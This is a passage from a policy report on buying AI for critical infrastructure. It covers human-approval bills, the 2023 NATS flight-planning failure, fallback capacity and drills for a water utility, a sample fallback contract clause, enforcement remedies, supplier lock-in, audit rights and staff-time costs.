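- **Ohio.** The Ohio House's *Am. H. B. No. 392* would require a risk management policy before the AI enters service or within a reasonable period afterwards. According to the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page, the bill had cleared a committee by August 2026 but not the full House.
- **New Hampshire.** NH Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026) shows that the bill mentioned such a policy only as an interest that could justify a restriction. It didn't become law, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent for interim study.

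California legislators focused on human approval. SB 833, a 2025 bill, would have required state agencies to have a person monitor AI that runs critical infrastructure and approve its proposed actions, according to a California Assembly analysis. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that the bill stalled in the Assembly. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again in 2026 with SB 1011, which applied to electric and gas utilities. An early version would have banned the use of high-risk systems without human approval, including for changes to operating settings and valve positions, according to a California Senate analysis.

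By May, SB 1011 instead required the state utility commission to write standards by 2028. That text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), would make utilities keep enough staff for "meaningful human review". LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows that McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May.

A system that requires human approval still needs a fallback mode, because a person can reject a recommended valve position without knowing which position to use instead. But the staffing condition is worth borrowing for a contract or funding condition, since one person can't review hundreds of recommendations and also run the plant by hand.

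### One flight plan at NATS

The failure at NATS on 28 August 2023 shows what can happen when a fallback mode is safe but has too little capacity. The system that failed was conventional software with no AI component. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK aviation regulator.

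Airlines file a plan for every flight. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, adds waypoints (named points along the route) and forwards the plan to NATS. NATS software picks out the part of the route in UK airspace and sends it to controllers' workstations.

At 08:32 the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. In the airline's original plan, however, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. As designed, the software disconnected itself so that it couldn't send bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same thing. Both systems had stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

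NATS had seven terminals in its main control centre for entering flight plans by hand. Staff there could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour. The controllers' system held four hours of processed data, but staff had to keep updating it as flights changed speed, height or route. NATS told the panel that after about two hours, changes would come in faster than staff could enter them, however much data the system had stored.

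| Time | Event | Limit on flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Main and backup systems stop; manual entry begins | None |
| 09:06 | NATS first contacts the on-call engineer, who is off site | None |
| 11:00 | First restrictions take effect | 360 |
| 11:47 | The on-call engineer arrives on site | 360 |
| 12:30 | Tighter restrictions; stored data runs out two minutes later | 60 |
| 12:39 | First call with the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft | 60 |
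| 13:00 | Tightest restrictions | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 18:03 | Restrictions end | None |

The disruption affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure.

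The supplier contributed to both the fault and the repair. NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate waypoint names. Frequentis Comsoft found the coding more complex than expected and left out the necessary logic, and neither company's tests caught the omission. Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of NATS's call. The faulty flight plan was still at the front of a queue and stopped the system every time engineers reconnected it, so they had to move the plan out of the way.

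Automatic processing resumed 1 hour 48 minutes after that call. If NATS had called the supplier at 09:06, when it contacted its own engineer, and the work had taken as long, processing would have resumed at 10:54, just before the first restrictions. The work might have taken longer, because by 12:39 NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes. Still, a contract can require staff to call the supplier after a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, instead of waiting until they have tried everything else.

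The panel made 34 recommendations. These have the most bearing on a fallback requirement:

- NATS should review its contingency arrangements so that it can avoid flight restrictions for as long as possible.
- It should match the engineers on site to the level of traffic, and not mainly to planned maintenance.
- It should review how it checks software, and explain which of its systems have backups with different software.
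- The aviation industry should rehearse major incidents regularly.
- The regulator should give more weight to the effect of contingency modes on capacity when it chooses which systems to audit.

NATS estimated that matching 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year. The panel agreed that this wasn't justified, partly because more typing would mean more errors. On cost alone, the decision is less clear, because the failure cost as much as seven to nine years of those salaries. But airlines bore about £65 million of that cost, and passengers and others bore much of the rest. An operator that doesn't pay for a long outage has less reason to buy a good fallback, so a regulator or funder may need to set the minimum capacity.

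### A backup that fails differently

NATS's main and backup systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds. This separation protects against a fire or a broken cable, but not against a fault in the software that both systems run. Two copies of a trained model will likewise usually make the same mistake on the same input, and they may keep running after they make it.

A system with a good record still needs a backup that works differently. The NATS software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without this fault. By the calculation used for acceptance tests, that record only rules out failure rates above about one in 5 million. At roughly 3 million plans a year, the software could still fail every 20 months.

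Buying a second model from another company may help less than it seems. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar idea with conventional software in 1986. They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs were hard for everyone. Two forecasting models trained on the same mild winters could both miss the same cold morning.

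The contract should therefore require the supplier to list everything the AI component and its backup share, including software, training data, live sensors, cloud services and weather forecasts. The operator can then test what happens when each shared item fails, and should also feed the backup the inputs that made the AI fail. The panel thought NATS's system should have set aside the faulty flight plan, and Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the plan shouldn't have reached the backup.

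NATS told the panel that cost is the main obstacle to using separately developed software more widely. Many AI buyers have a cheaper option because they can keep the conventional method that the AI is replacing. That method already works, and its weaknesses differ from the AI's, so it can serve as a backup.

### How long can a water utility wait?

Suppose a treatment plant has 3,500 cubic metres of usable storage and the town uses 400 an hour. If treatment stops, the tanks last 8.75 hours. Staff need one hour to diagnose the fault and two to reach the plant and its pumping station, which leaves 5.75 hours. If they then need four hours to restart treatment by hand, 1.75 hours of supply remain, or 700 cubic metres.

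That margin disappears on a hot day. At 600 cubic metres an hour, the tanks last 5.8 hours, and only 2.8 remain when staff arrive. The utility can save an hour by sending people as soon as the alarm sounds and diagnosing the fault while they travel. Even then, a four-hour restart would finish ten minutes after the tanks run dry, but a three-hour restart would leave 50 minutes to spare, so three hours is a reasonable *takeover time* to require. The NATS engineer, by comparison, arrived 3 hours 15 minutes after the failure because staff tried to fix it remotely first.

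Manual output matters as much as the takeover time. If staff could treat only 300 cubic metres an hour by hand on an ordinary day, the tanks would keep losing 100 cubic metres an hour, and the 700 left after a four-hour restart would be gone in seven hours. The calculation also assumes that the water in the tanks is safe. If a wrong dose goes unnoticed, unsafe water flows into the tanks and the utility may have no usable storage, so an independent sensor has to stop the flow before that happens.

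The takeover time determines the staffing. Suppose manual operation takes two people at the plant and one at the pumping station. Covering a day in two 12-hour shifts takes six people, and if a quarter of the staff are usually away, the utility needs eight trained people. They could work these shifts for a few days. A longer outage would need about 13 people working 40 hours a week, so the contract should require the supplier to fix the fault within three days or send staff to help.

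If each of the eight practises twice a year in groups of three, the utility needs six drills a year. One should be an unannounced call-out at night to check the travel time. Another should take place in the season of highest demand. At four hours each, the six drills take 72 hours of staff time.

### Keeping the skill and the equipment

Drills matter because people lose skills they don't use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that staff in automated process plants get little practice but must take over when something unusual goes wrong. They may then need more skill than they did before automation.

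Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The sample was small, and flying differs from water treatment, but the result suggests that water plant staff should practise judging which dose the water needs. They are probably more likely to lose that skill than to forget how to open a valve.

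A drill should therefore make staff choose the dose from their own measurements. CISA similarly advises training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate sensors or what they can see and hear. Someone should also record who took part. American airline pilots must each have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. NATS also had data entry terminals at its second control centre, but nobody had trained the staff there to enter full flight plans, so the terminals added almost nothing on the day.

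The old equipment also needs spare parts, calibration and people who understand it. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel heard that the experts who keep NATS's ageing flight data systems running will in effect have retired by 2030, the year the systems are due to be replaced. Earlier plans were to replace them in the 2000s, and then in 2015. An operator that keeps an old system as a backup can also lose the people who understand it, and may notice only when it needs the backup.

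Using the old method regularly is the best way to keep it working, and may cost less than leaving it idle and repairing it later. If AI dosing saves 14% of a plant's chemicals, as the Hwaseong plant's promoters report, running without AI one day in twenty reduces the saving by 0.7 percentage points. Practice on a live plant carries some risk, so staff can start on calm days with an experienced colleague present, and rehearse storms in a simulator.

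### A fallback clause for a dosing model

This clause is for the plant in the example. The figures are illustrative.

> 1. **Off switch.** The operator can disable the AI component at any time, on site or from the control room, without the supplier's help or an internet connection.
> 2. **Automatic switch.** If a sensor reading freezes or a dose leaves the range in Annex C, the conventional controller shall take over within one minute.
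> 3. **Independence.** The conventional controller shall use separate hardware, software and sensors from the AI component. The supplier shall list anything the two share.
> 4. **Takeover test.** Before acceptance, the operator's staff shall disable both the AI component and the conventional controller. Within three hours of arriving, they shall produce safe water at 600 cubic metres an hour. The supplier shall correct any feature of the product that prevents this.
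> 5. **Support.** A qualified engineer from the supplier shall join a call within 30 minutes of a request, at any hour. The supplier shall repair the fault within three days or send staff to help run the plant.
> 6. **Return to service.** The AI component shall not resume control until the supplier has explained the fault and the product has handled the same inputs correctly.
> 7. **Existing controls.** The supplier shall not remove or disable the plant's existing controls during the contract.

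Montana's original bill called for human control within "a reasonable amount of time", which the parties could have interpreted differently. Item 4 gives a time and an output that anyone can measure. It makes the supplier responsible only for the product, because the supplier can't control how well the operator trains its staff. A funder or regulator that wants the drills to continue after acceptance has to require the operator to run them.

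Many small utilities don't have eight people to train. They could share trained staff with neighbouring towns or build more storage, at 400 cubic metres for each extra hour of ordinary demand. If they can do neither, they should probably buy a tool that recommends doses and let staff make the decision. Staff would then practise every day, as long as they don't simply accept whatever the tool suggests.

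## Enforcing the contract, and whether purchasing power changes suppliers

Requirements for tests, reports and fallback modes bind a supplier only if the operator can respond when the supplier ignores them. A contract can give the operator several remedies, from withholding a payment to ending the contract. The severe remedies are the hardest to use, because an operator that can't run its service without the AI component harms itself by switching it off, and the supplier knows that.

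### From withheld payment to termination

Withholding payment is the easiest remedy because the service continues. It works best before the operator accepts the product. If an operator buys a forecasting tool for $1 million and holds back 30% until the tool passes its tests, the supplier has $300,000 to lose. Once the tool is in service at an annual fee of $100,000, withholding a quarter's fee puts only $25,000 at stake, which may be less than the cost of retraining the model. The contract can increase the supplier's potential loss somewhat by setting a deduction for each kind of failure. Each deduction should be a reasonable estimate of the operator's loss, because courts may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment. The contract should also bar the supplier from cutting off the service during a payment dispute.

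In a correction plan, the supplier states what it will fix, by when, and how the operator can check. Even an operator that depends on the supplier can credibly demand one, because both sides want the product to work. The main risk is delay, so the contract should set a deadline and make the next remedy available automatically if the product fails its retest.

The plan also needs a measurable requirement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report from the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how the Defense Department started Maven, a military project that finds potential targets in images, without well-defined requirements. Officials then found that they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables.

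An operator can credibly suspend an AI system only for as long as the fallback mode lasts. If staff can run the plant by hand for three days and the repair takes two weeks, the supplier can expect the operator to resume using the unrepaired system on day four. This is true even if the contract gives an unlimited right to suspend, as GSA's clause for language models does. Going back to the previous version is often more realistic. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), which proposes contract terms for AI in public spaces, includes agreed triggers for pausing a system and for rolling it back.

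To suspend an AI component, the operator must also be able to switch it off separately from the rest of the system. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but several employees struggled to disable AI features that suppliers had added to software their cities couldn't do without. A grid operator could have the same trouble with an AI feature built into its main control system.

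Step-in rights let the operator, or a company it appoints, temporarily take over the supplier's work. They are most credible when the supplier has gone bankrupt or stopped responding. They are weak in a dispute over accuracy, because an outsider is unlikely to repair an unfamiliar model faster than its developers could. Whoever steps in needs the model, the code and data for retraining it, and control of the servers it runs on. A third party can hold copies, and an engineer should rebuild the model from them once a year to check that they work. If the product relies on another company's model over the internet, the supplier probably has no copy of that model to hand over.

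A threat to terminate a contract is credible only if the operator can keep running until a replacement works, which may take years. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a federal contract can take two years to award. In 2023 the department retired a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it improved too little on existing tools to justify its cost. But the tool had never entered production, so nobody depended on it.

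*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes a case where replacing a system took much longer. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015, but the state didn't replace it until 2022. An exit clause should therefore require the supplier to keep the service running at the current price during a long handover. It should also say who pays to restore the old controls, and any limit on that payment should be higher than the 25% in GSA's clause.

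### Lock-in and how to limit it

An operator is locked in when leaving a supplier costs more than staying. Suppose a fault costs the operator $80,000 a year and the contract has five years left, so staying costs $400,000. The supplier can safely ignore a threat to leave if switching would cost $500,000, but the threat is credible if switching would cost $250,000.

Switching suppliers tends to get harder over time. Kim and Kesari point out that staff learn the supplier's system instead of the underlying task, and that the data a new supplier would need may be hard to export. They also use the Electronic Privacy Information Center's 2023 dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts, in which the average contract lasted seven years. They observe that after an AI project fails, governments often sign a longer contract with a more established company.

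The operator can keep its switching costs down with three kinds of rights, provided it tests them while the relationship is still good:

| What to secure | Contract term | Yearly check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Export of inputs, outputs and staff responses in a common format, with the right to give them to a competitor | Load an export into another product |
| Models and logs | The right to run the last accepted version for two years after the contract ends; logs on the operator's own servers | Run that version without a connection to the supplier |
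| A second supplier | The right to run a competing product on the same live data | Compare the two products' errors |

Buyers can easily forget to secure the right to share a model's outputs. FEMA, the US disaster agency, couldn't share the results of a storm damage assessment model with its federal and state partners because it hadn't obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract.

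A second supplier is most practical for forecasts, since two forecasts can run side by side and the operator can use either. The Australian grid operator could replace a supplier's faulty forecasts in August 2025 because it was still producing its own. Only one product at a time can control a dosing pump, but a competitor's model can run alongside it without controlling the pump. An operator would have less reason to use any of these rights if it owned part of its supplier, an arrangement the FAA has discussed.

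### Audit rights and the people to use them

An audit right lets the operator inspect the supplier's test records, change history and, if necessary, the model itself. The right is of little use unless someone can interpret what the inspection finds. A city employee told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for a standard measure of how well a model fits its data, but couldn't judge whether the answers were good. In another city, the supplier of a gunshot detector provided no evaluations, so staff devised their own. Four interviewees had evaluated AI products themselves, while seven thought monitoring and audits were the supplier's job.

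Federal agencies have similar trouble. Officials at all five agencies that GAO studied reported limited access to experts such as data scientists.

The operator's engineers can check a forecast against meter readings, but examining training data or code takes a specialist. The contract should therefore let the operator appoint an outside specialist, and let the supplier object only if that person works for a competitor. Sanchez-Graells (2023) argues in *Some thoughts on the US' Executive Order* that the specialist also shouldn't be involved in using the product later, because an interest in using it could bias the test. One audit a year and another after each serious incident would be a reasonable minimum, with the supplier paying if the audit finds a breach.

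### What public buyers get in practice

Public AI contracts often give the buyer little to enforce. Kim and Kesari, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They counted 77% as boilerplate, 5.3% as transparency terms such as audit rights and reporting duties, 3.0% as cybersecurity terms, and 2.4% as fairness and accountability terms. The average contract had about 18 provisions, one of them on transparency.

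The 77% figure for boilerplate overstates the problem, because boilerplate includes indemnification clauses, which determine who pays for harm, and one good testing clause can matter more than a dozen standard ones. The scarcity of transparency terms is more worrying, because an operator without audit rights or incident reports may never learn that the supplier has broken the contract.

Many purchases also skip the stage at which a buyer could add such terms. Johnson and colleagues found that cities mostly acquired AI without a competitive tender, for example through free subscriptions, staff purchasing cards or another government's contract. To meet a deadline, FEMA used an existing contract to acquire a tool that helps write disaster plans, and then couldn't require the supplier to test it after the award. Control-room software usually costs too much for a purchasing card, but a weather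 or demand forecast might be cheap enough to buy with one.

When cities did ask for information, suppliers often refused and cited intellectual property. Whether the purchase went ahead then depended on who had the authority to reject it. One city's policy required an AI review before any purchase, and its IT director turned down a product when the supplier called basic performance information proprietary. Reviewers elsewhere lacked that power, and purchases went ahead anyway. An operator can fix this at little cost by giving its control-room engineers a veto.

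The city interviews overrepresent large cities, and GAO warns that its sample of 13 AI acquisitions, covering 44 contracts and agreements, isn't representative. None of the 13 was for AI that ran a power grid, airspace or a water system. The studies also mostly describe buyers with weak terms or little authority, so they can't show how suppliers would respond to strong terms that many buyers enforced.

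### Evidence from green buildings

The best evidence that public purchasing rules can change a private market comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied Californian cities that set environmental standards for their own buildings but not for private ones. Most of these policies used LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. The study compared 26 such cities with 180 others between 2001 and 2008, matching them by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' concern for the environment.

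For each year that a city had its policy, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED than in the matched cities. That is nearly 30% of the average total of 7.4 registrations. Each year of a policy also added about 12% to registrations in 80 neighbouring cities that had no policy of their own.

Simcoe and Toffel explain this as the end of a deadlock. Developers didn't want to build to the standard until local architects and contractors knew it, and those professionals didn't want to learn it until they had customers, which city projects provided. The number of professionals with LEED qualifications rose in both groups of cities, which fits this explanation.

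Some of the evidence is weaker. When the researchers compared trends before and after a policy began, the increase was statistically significant in neighbouring cities but not in the cities that adopted the policy. Cities that adopt green policies may also differ from others in ways that matching doesn't capture. The study also counted registrations rather than energy savings.

The LEED result may not carry over to control-room AI. An architect could sit the LEED exam after some study and a fee of about $350, so many small firms could respond independently. A grid software company would have to redesign a product, and when only a handful of companies sell such products, each can wait to see whether buyers insist.

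Having few suppliers could also help, because a change by one may reach all its customers. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, expect this to happen because companies don't want to sell substantially different AI in every city or state. But a supplier could instead offer logs or test access as a paid extra and leave its standard product unchanged.

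Simcoe and Toffel urge caution about markets where governments buy a small share, private buyers gain little directly, or the standards are already mature. Grid and water operators buy most of the specialised software for their control rooms, so together they could have more influence over suppliers than cities have over construction. But cities could all use the same standard, LEED, and certified buildings could charge higher rents. No equivalent standard exists for a dosing model, and a supplier earns nothing extra for passing a test unless buyers reward it. The study therefore supports a shared test that many operators recognise, but gives little reason to expect that one utility's custom clause will change what a supplier sells to everyone else.

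### The case against regulating by contract

Sanchez-Graells criticises the EU's model clauses for leaving the hard details blank, but he also objects more broadly to regulating AI through contracts. Orla Lynskey's Jotwell review of his work identifies two assumptions that he rejects.

Governing AI through procurement assumes that purchasing staff can restrain the department they buy for, but they normally act on its behalf and may work within it. At a water utility, the official who should reject a dosing tool may report to the manager who wants it running by summer. Governing through procurement also assumes that the buyer sets the rules and the supplier follows them. Without detailed public guidance, buyers fall back on industry standards or the supplier's own preferences, so the supplier decides what "safe" means. Sanchez-Graells calls this "regulatory tunnelling". His alternative is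 an independent authority that certifies standards and approves public-sector AI before anyone uses it.

Licata (2025), in *Transformative Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the quality of an AI system often becomes clear only while the supplier is carrying out the contract, but much of procurement law concerns the choice of supplier. Effective human oversight also takes costly labour, so the buyer has a financial reason to ask for less oversight.

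Confidentiality makes it harder for others to notice these failures. An Idaho agency refused to disclose the formula it used to allocate benefits because it considered the formula a supplier's trade secret, according to Kim and Kesari. Even colleagues may not learn from a failure. FEMA staff discovered that the damage-assessment model struggled to tell different types of dwellings apart. They told the supplier but didn't document the problem for other FEMA staff who might use the same contract. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined systematically recorded such lessons, though all four have agreed to start.

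The public usually can't enforce the contract either. A family that falls ill from badly treated water may be able to sue for the harm, but it generally can't make the utility do a retest the contract requires. Naming a regulator or funder as a third-party beneficiary, as EPA's model clause for domestic products does, would let someone outside the deal enforce it.

Requirements also vary between buyers, which increases suppliers' costs. Small suppliers may find this hardest, since they have fewer lawyers to read each version. They also worry that documents sent to governments could reach competitors through public records requests, as one supplier told Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). Kim and Kesari argue that clear, standard terms would help newcomers that lack staff to deal with governments. Neither study counted suppliers that decided not to bid,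 so the size of this problem is unknown.

### Speed, fit and joint purchasing

The strongest reply to Sanchez-Graells is that an operator can add a clause to its next tender, whereas CIP-013 took effect more than four years after FERC ordered it. But a new clause applies only to new contracts. If contracts last seven years and expire evenly over time, a clause that every operator adopted today would cover only half of them after three and a half years.

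Buyers can also tailor a contract to the system it protects, for example by tying the limit on forecast errors to the operator's own reserve power. But the objection about expertise still applies to small utilities.

Joint purchasing addresses part of that objection. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José launched in 2023, has grown from more than 150 public agencies in March 2024 to about 900, and is becoming an independent non-profit. Its main tools are standard contract clauses and a fact sheet with 23 questions about an AI product, including its training data and test results. The clauses require suppliers to prepare for and correct AI incidents, and to let the buyer monitor and audit performance.

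The fact sheets have been disappointing so far. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed by suppliers and found that 21 gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the 39 reported an evaluation on public data. The coalition mainly checks whether suppliers have answered, not whether the answers are correct. The researchers, who volunteered with the coalition during the study, still found the sheets useful for starting a conversation. An operator could use one to choose which products to test, but would still need to test them.

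The shared clauses are more promising because a buyer can enforce them, but each agency signs its own contract. Most of the cities in the interview study planned to adopt only the clauses they considered most important, so a supplier could still agree to different terms with each one.

Governments can also buy through a joint contract. Under NASPO ValuePoint, a US purchasing programme, one state negotiates terms that other governments can use. More than four in five contracts in the 2023 dataset came through it. Joint contracts could quickly spread a good testing clause, or the lack of one, to many buyers. Operators that share a supplier would probably do best to agree on a few terms, such as incident notice and data export, and each set their own limits on errors.

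### What the requirements cost in staff time

Nobody seems to have measured how much tests, reports and fallback modes for AI cost a utility. Kim and Kesari note that San José's privacy office reviews AI purchases without a dedicated budget, but its staff still spend time on the reviews. The estimate below covers the first year, and its accuracy depends on its assumptions.

The small utility has three staff and buys one tool that recommends coagulant doses. The large one has 2,000 staff, 60 of them in control rooms, and buys six AI products. Both run each product in shadow operation for 26 weeks. An hour of staff time costs $75 including benefits, and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year.

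| Task | Small utility (hours) | Large utility (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Write clauses and set limits | 20 | 6 products × 60 = 360 |
| Prepare past data for tests | 60 | 6 × 200 = 1,200 |
| Acceptance tests | 2 people × 8 = 16 | 6 × 80 = 480 |
| Check shadow operation | 26 weeks × 2 = 52 | 6 × 26 × 6 = 936 |
| Set up incident reporting | 12 | 120 |
| Monthly incident totals | 12 × 1 = 12 | 6 × 12 × 4 = 288 |
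| Investigate near misses | 2 incidents × 8 = 16 | 24 incidents × 12 = 288 |
| Write fallback procedures | 24 | 6 × 80 = 480 |
| Takeover tests | 3 people × 8 = 24 | 6 × 10 people × 8 = 480 |
| Drills | 4 drills × 3 people × 4 = 48 | 60 people × 16 = 960 |
| **Total** | **284** | **5,592** |
| **Cost** | **$21,300** | **$419,400** |

Later years cost less. Suppose each product has two model updates a year, and each retest takes 24 hours at the small utility and 40 at the large one. If incident reports and drills continue as before, the small utility would need 124 hours a year ($9,300) and the large one 2,016 hours ($151,200).

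The estimate leaves out equipment, outside engineers and any increase in the supplier's price. An outside engineer could easily cost more than the small utility's own staff time. The number of incidents is the least certain assumption, since a poor product could cause far more than two near misses a year.

The large utility spends about 20 times as many hours as the small one, but those hours make up less than 0.2% of its total staff time. For the small utility the share is about 5%, and the three people who run the plant also do this work. If five towns wrote the contract clauses together, each would spend four hours on them instead of 20, which is a small saving. They would save more time by sharing an engineer to prepare the test data and check the results.
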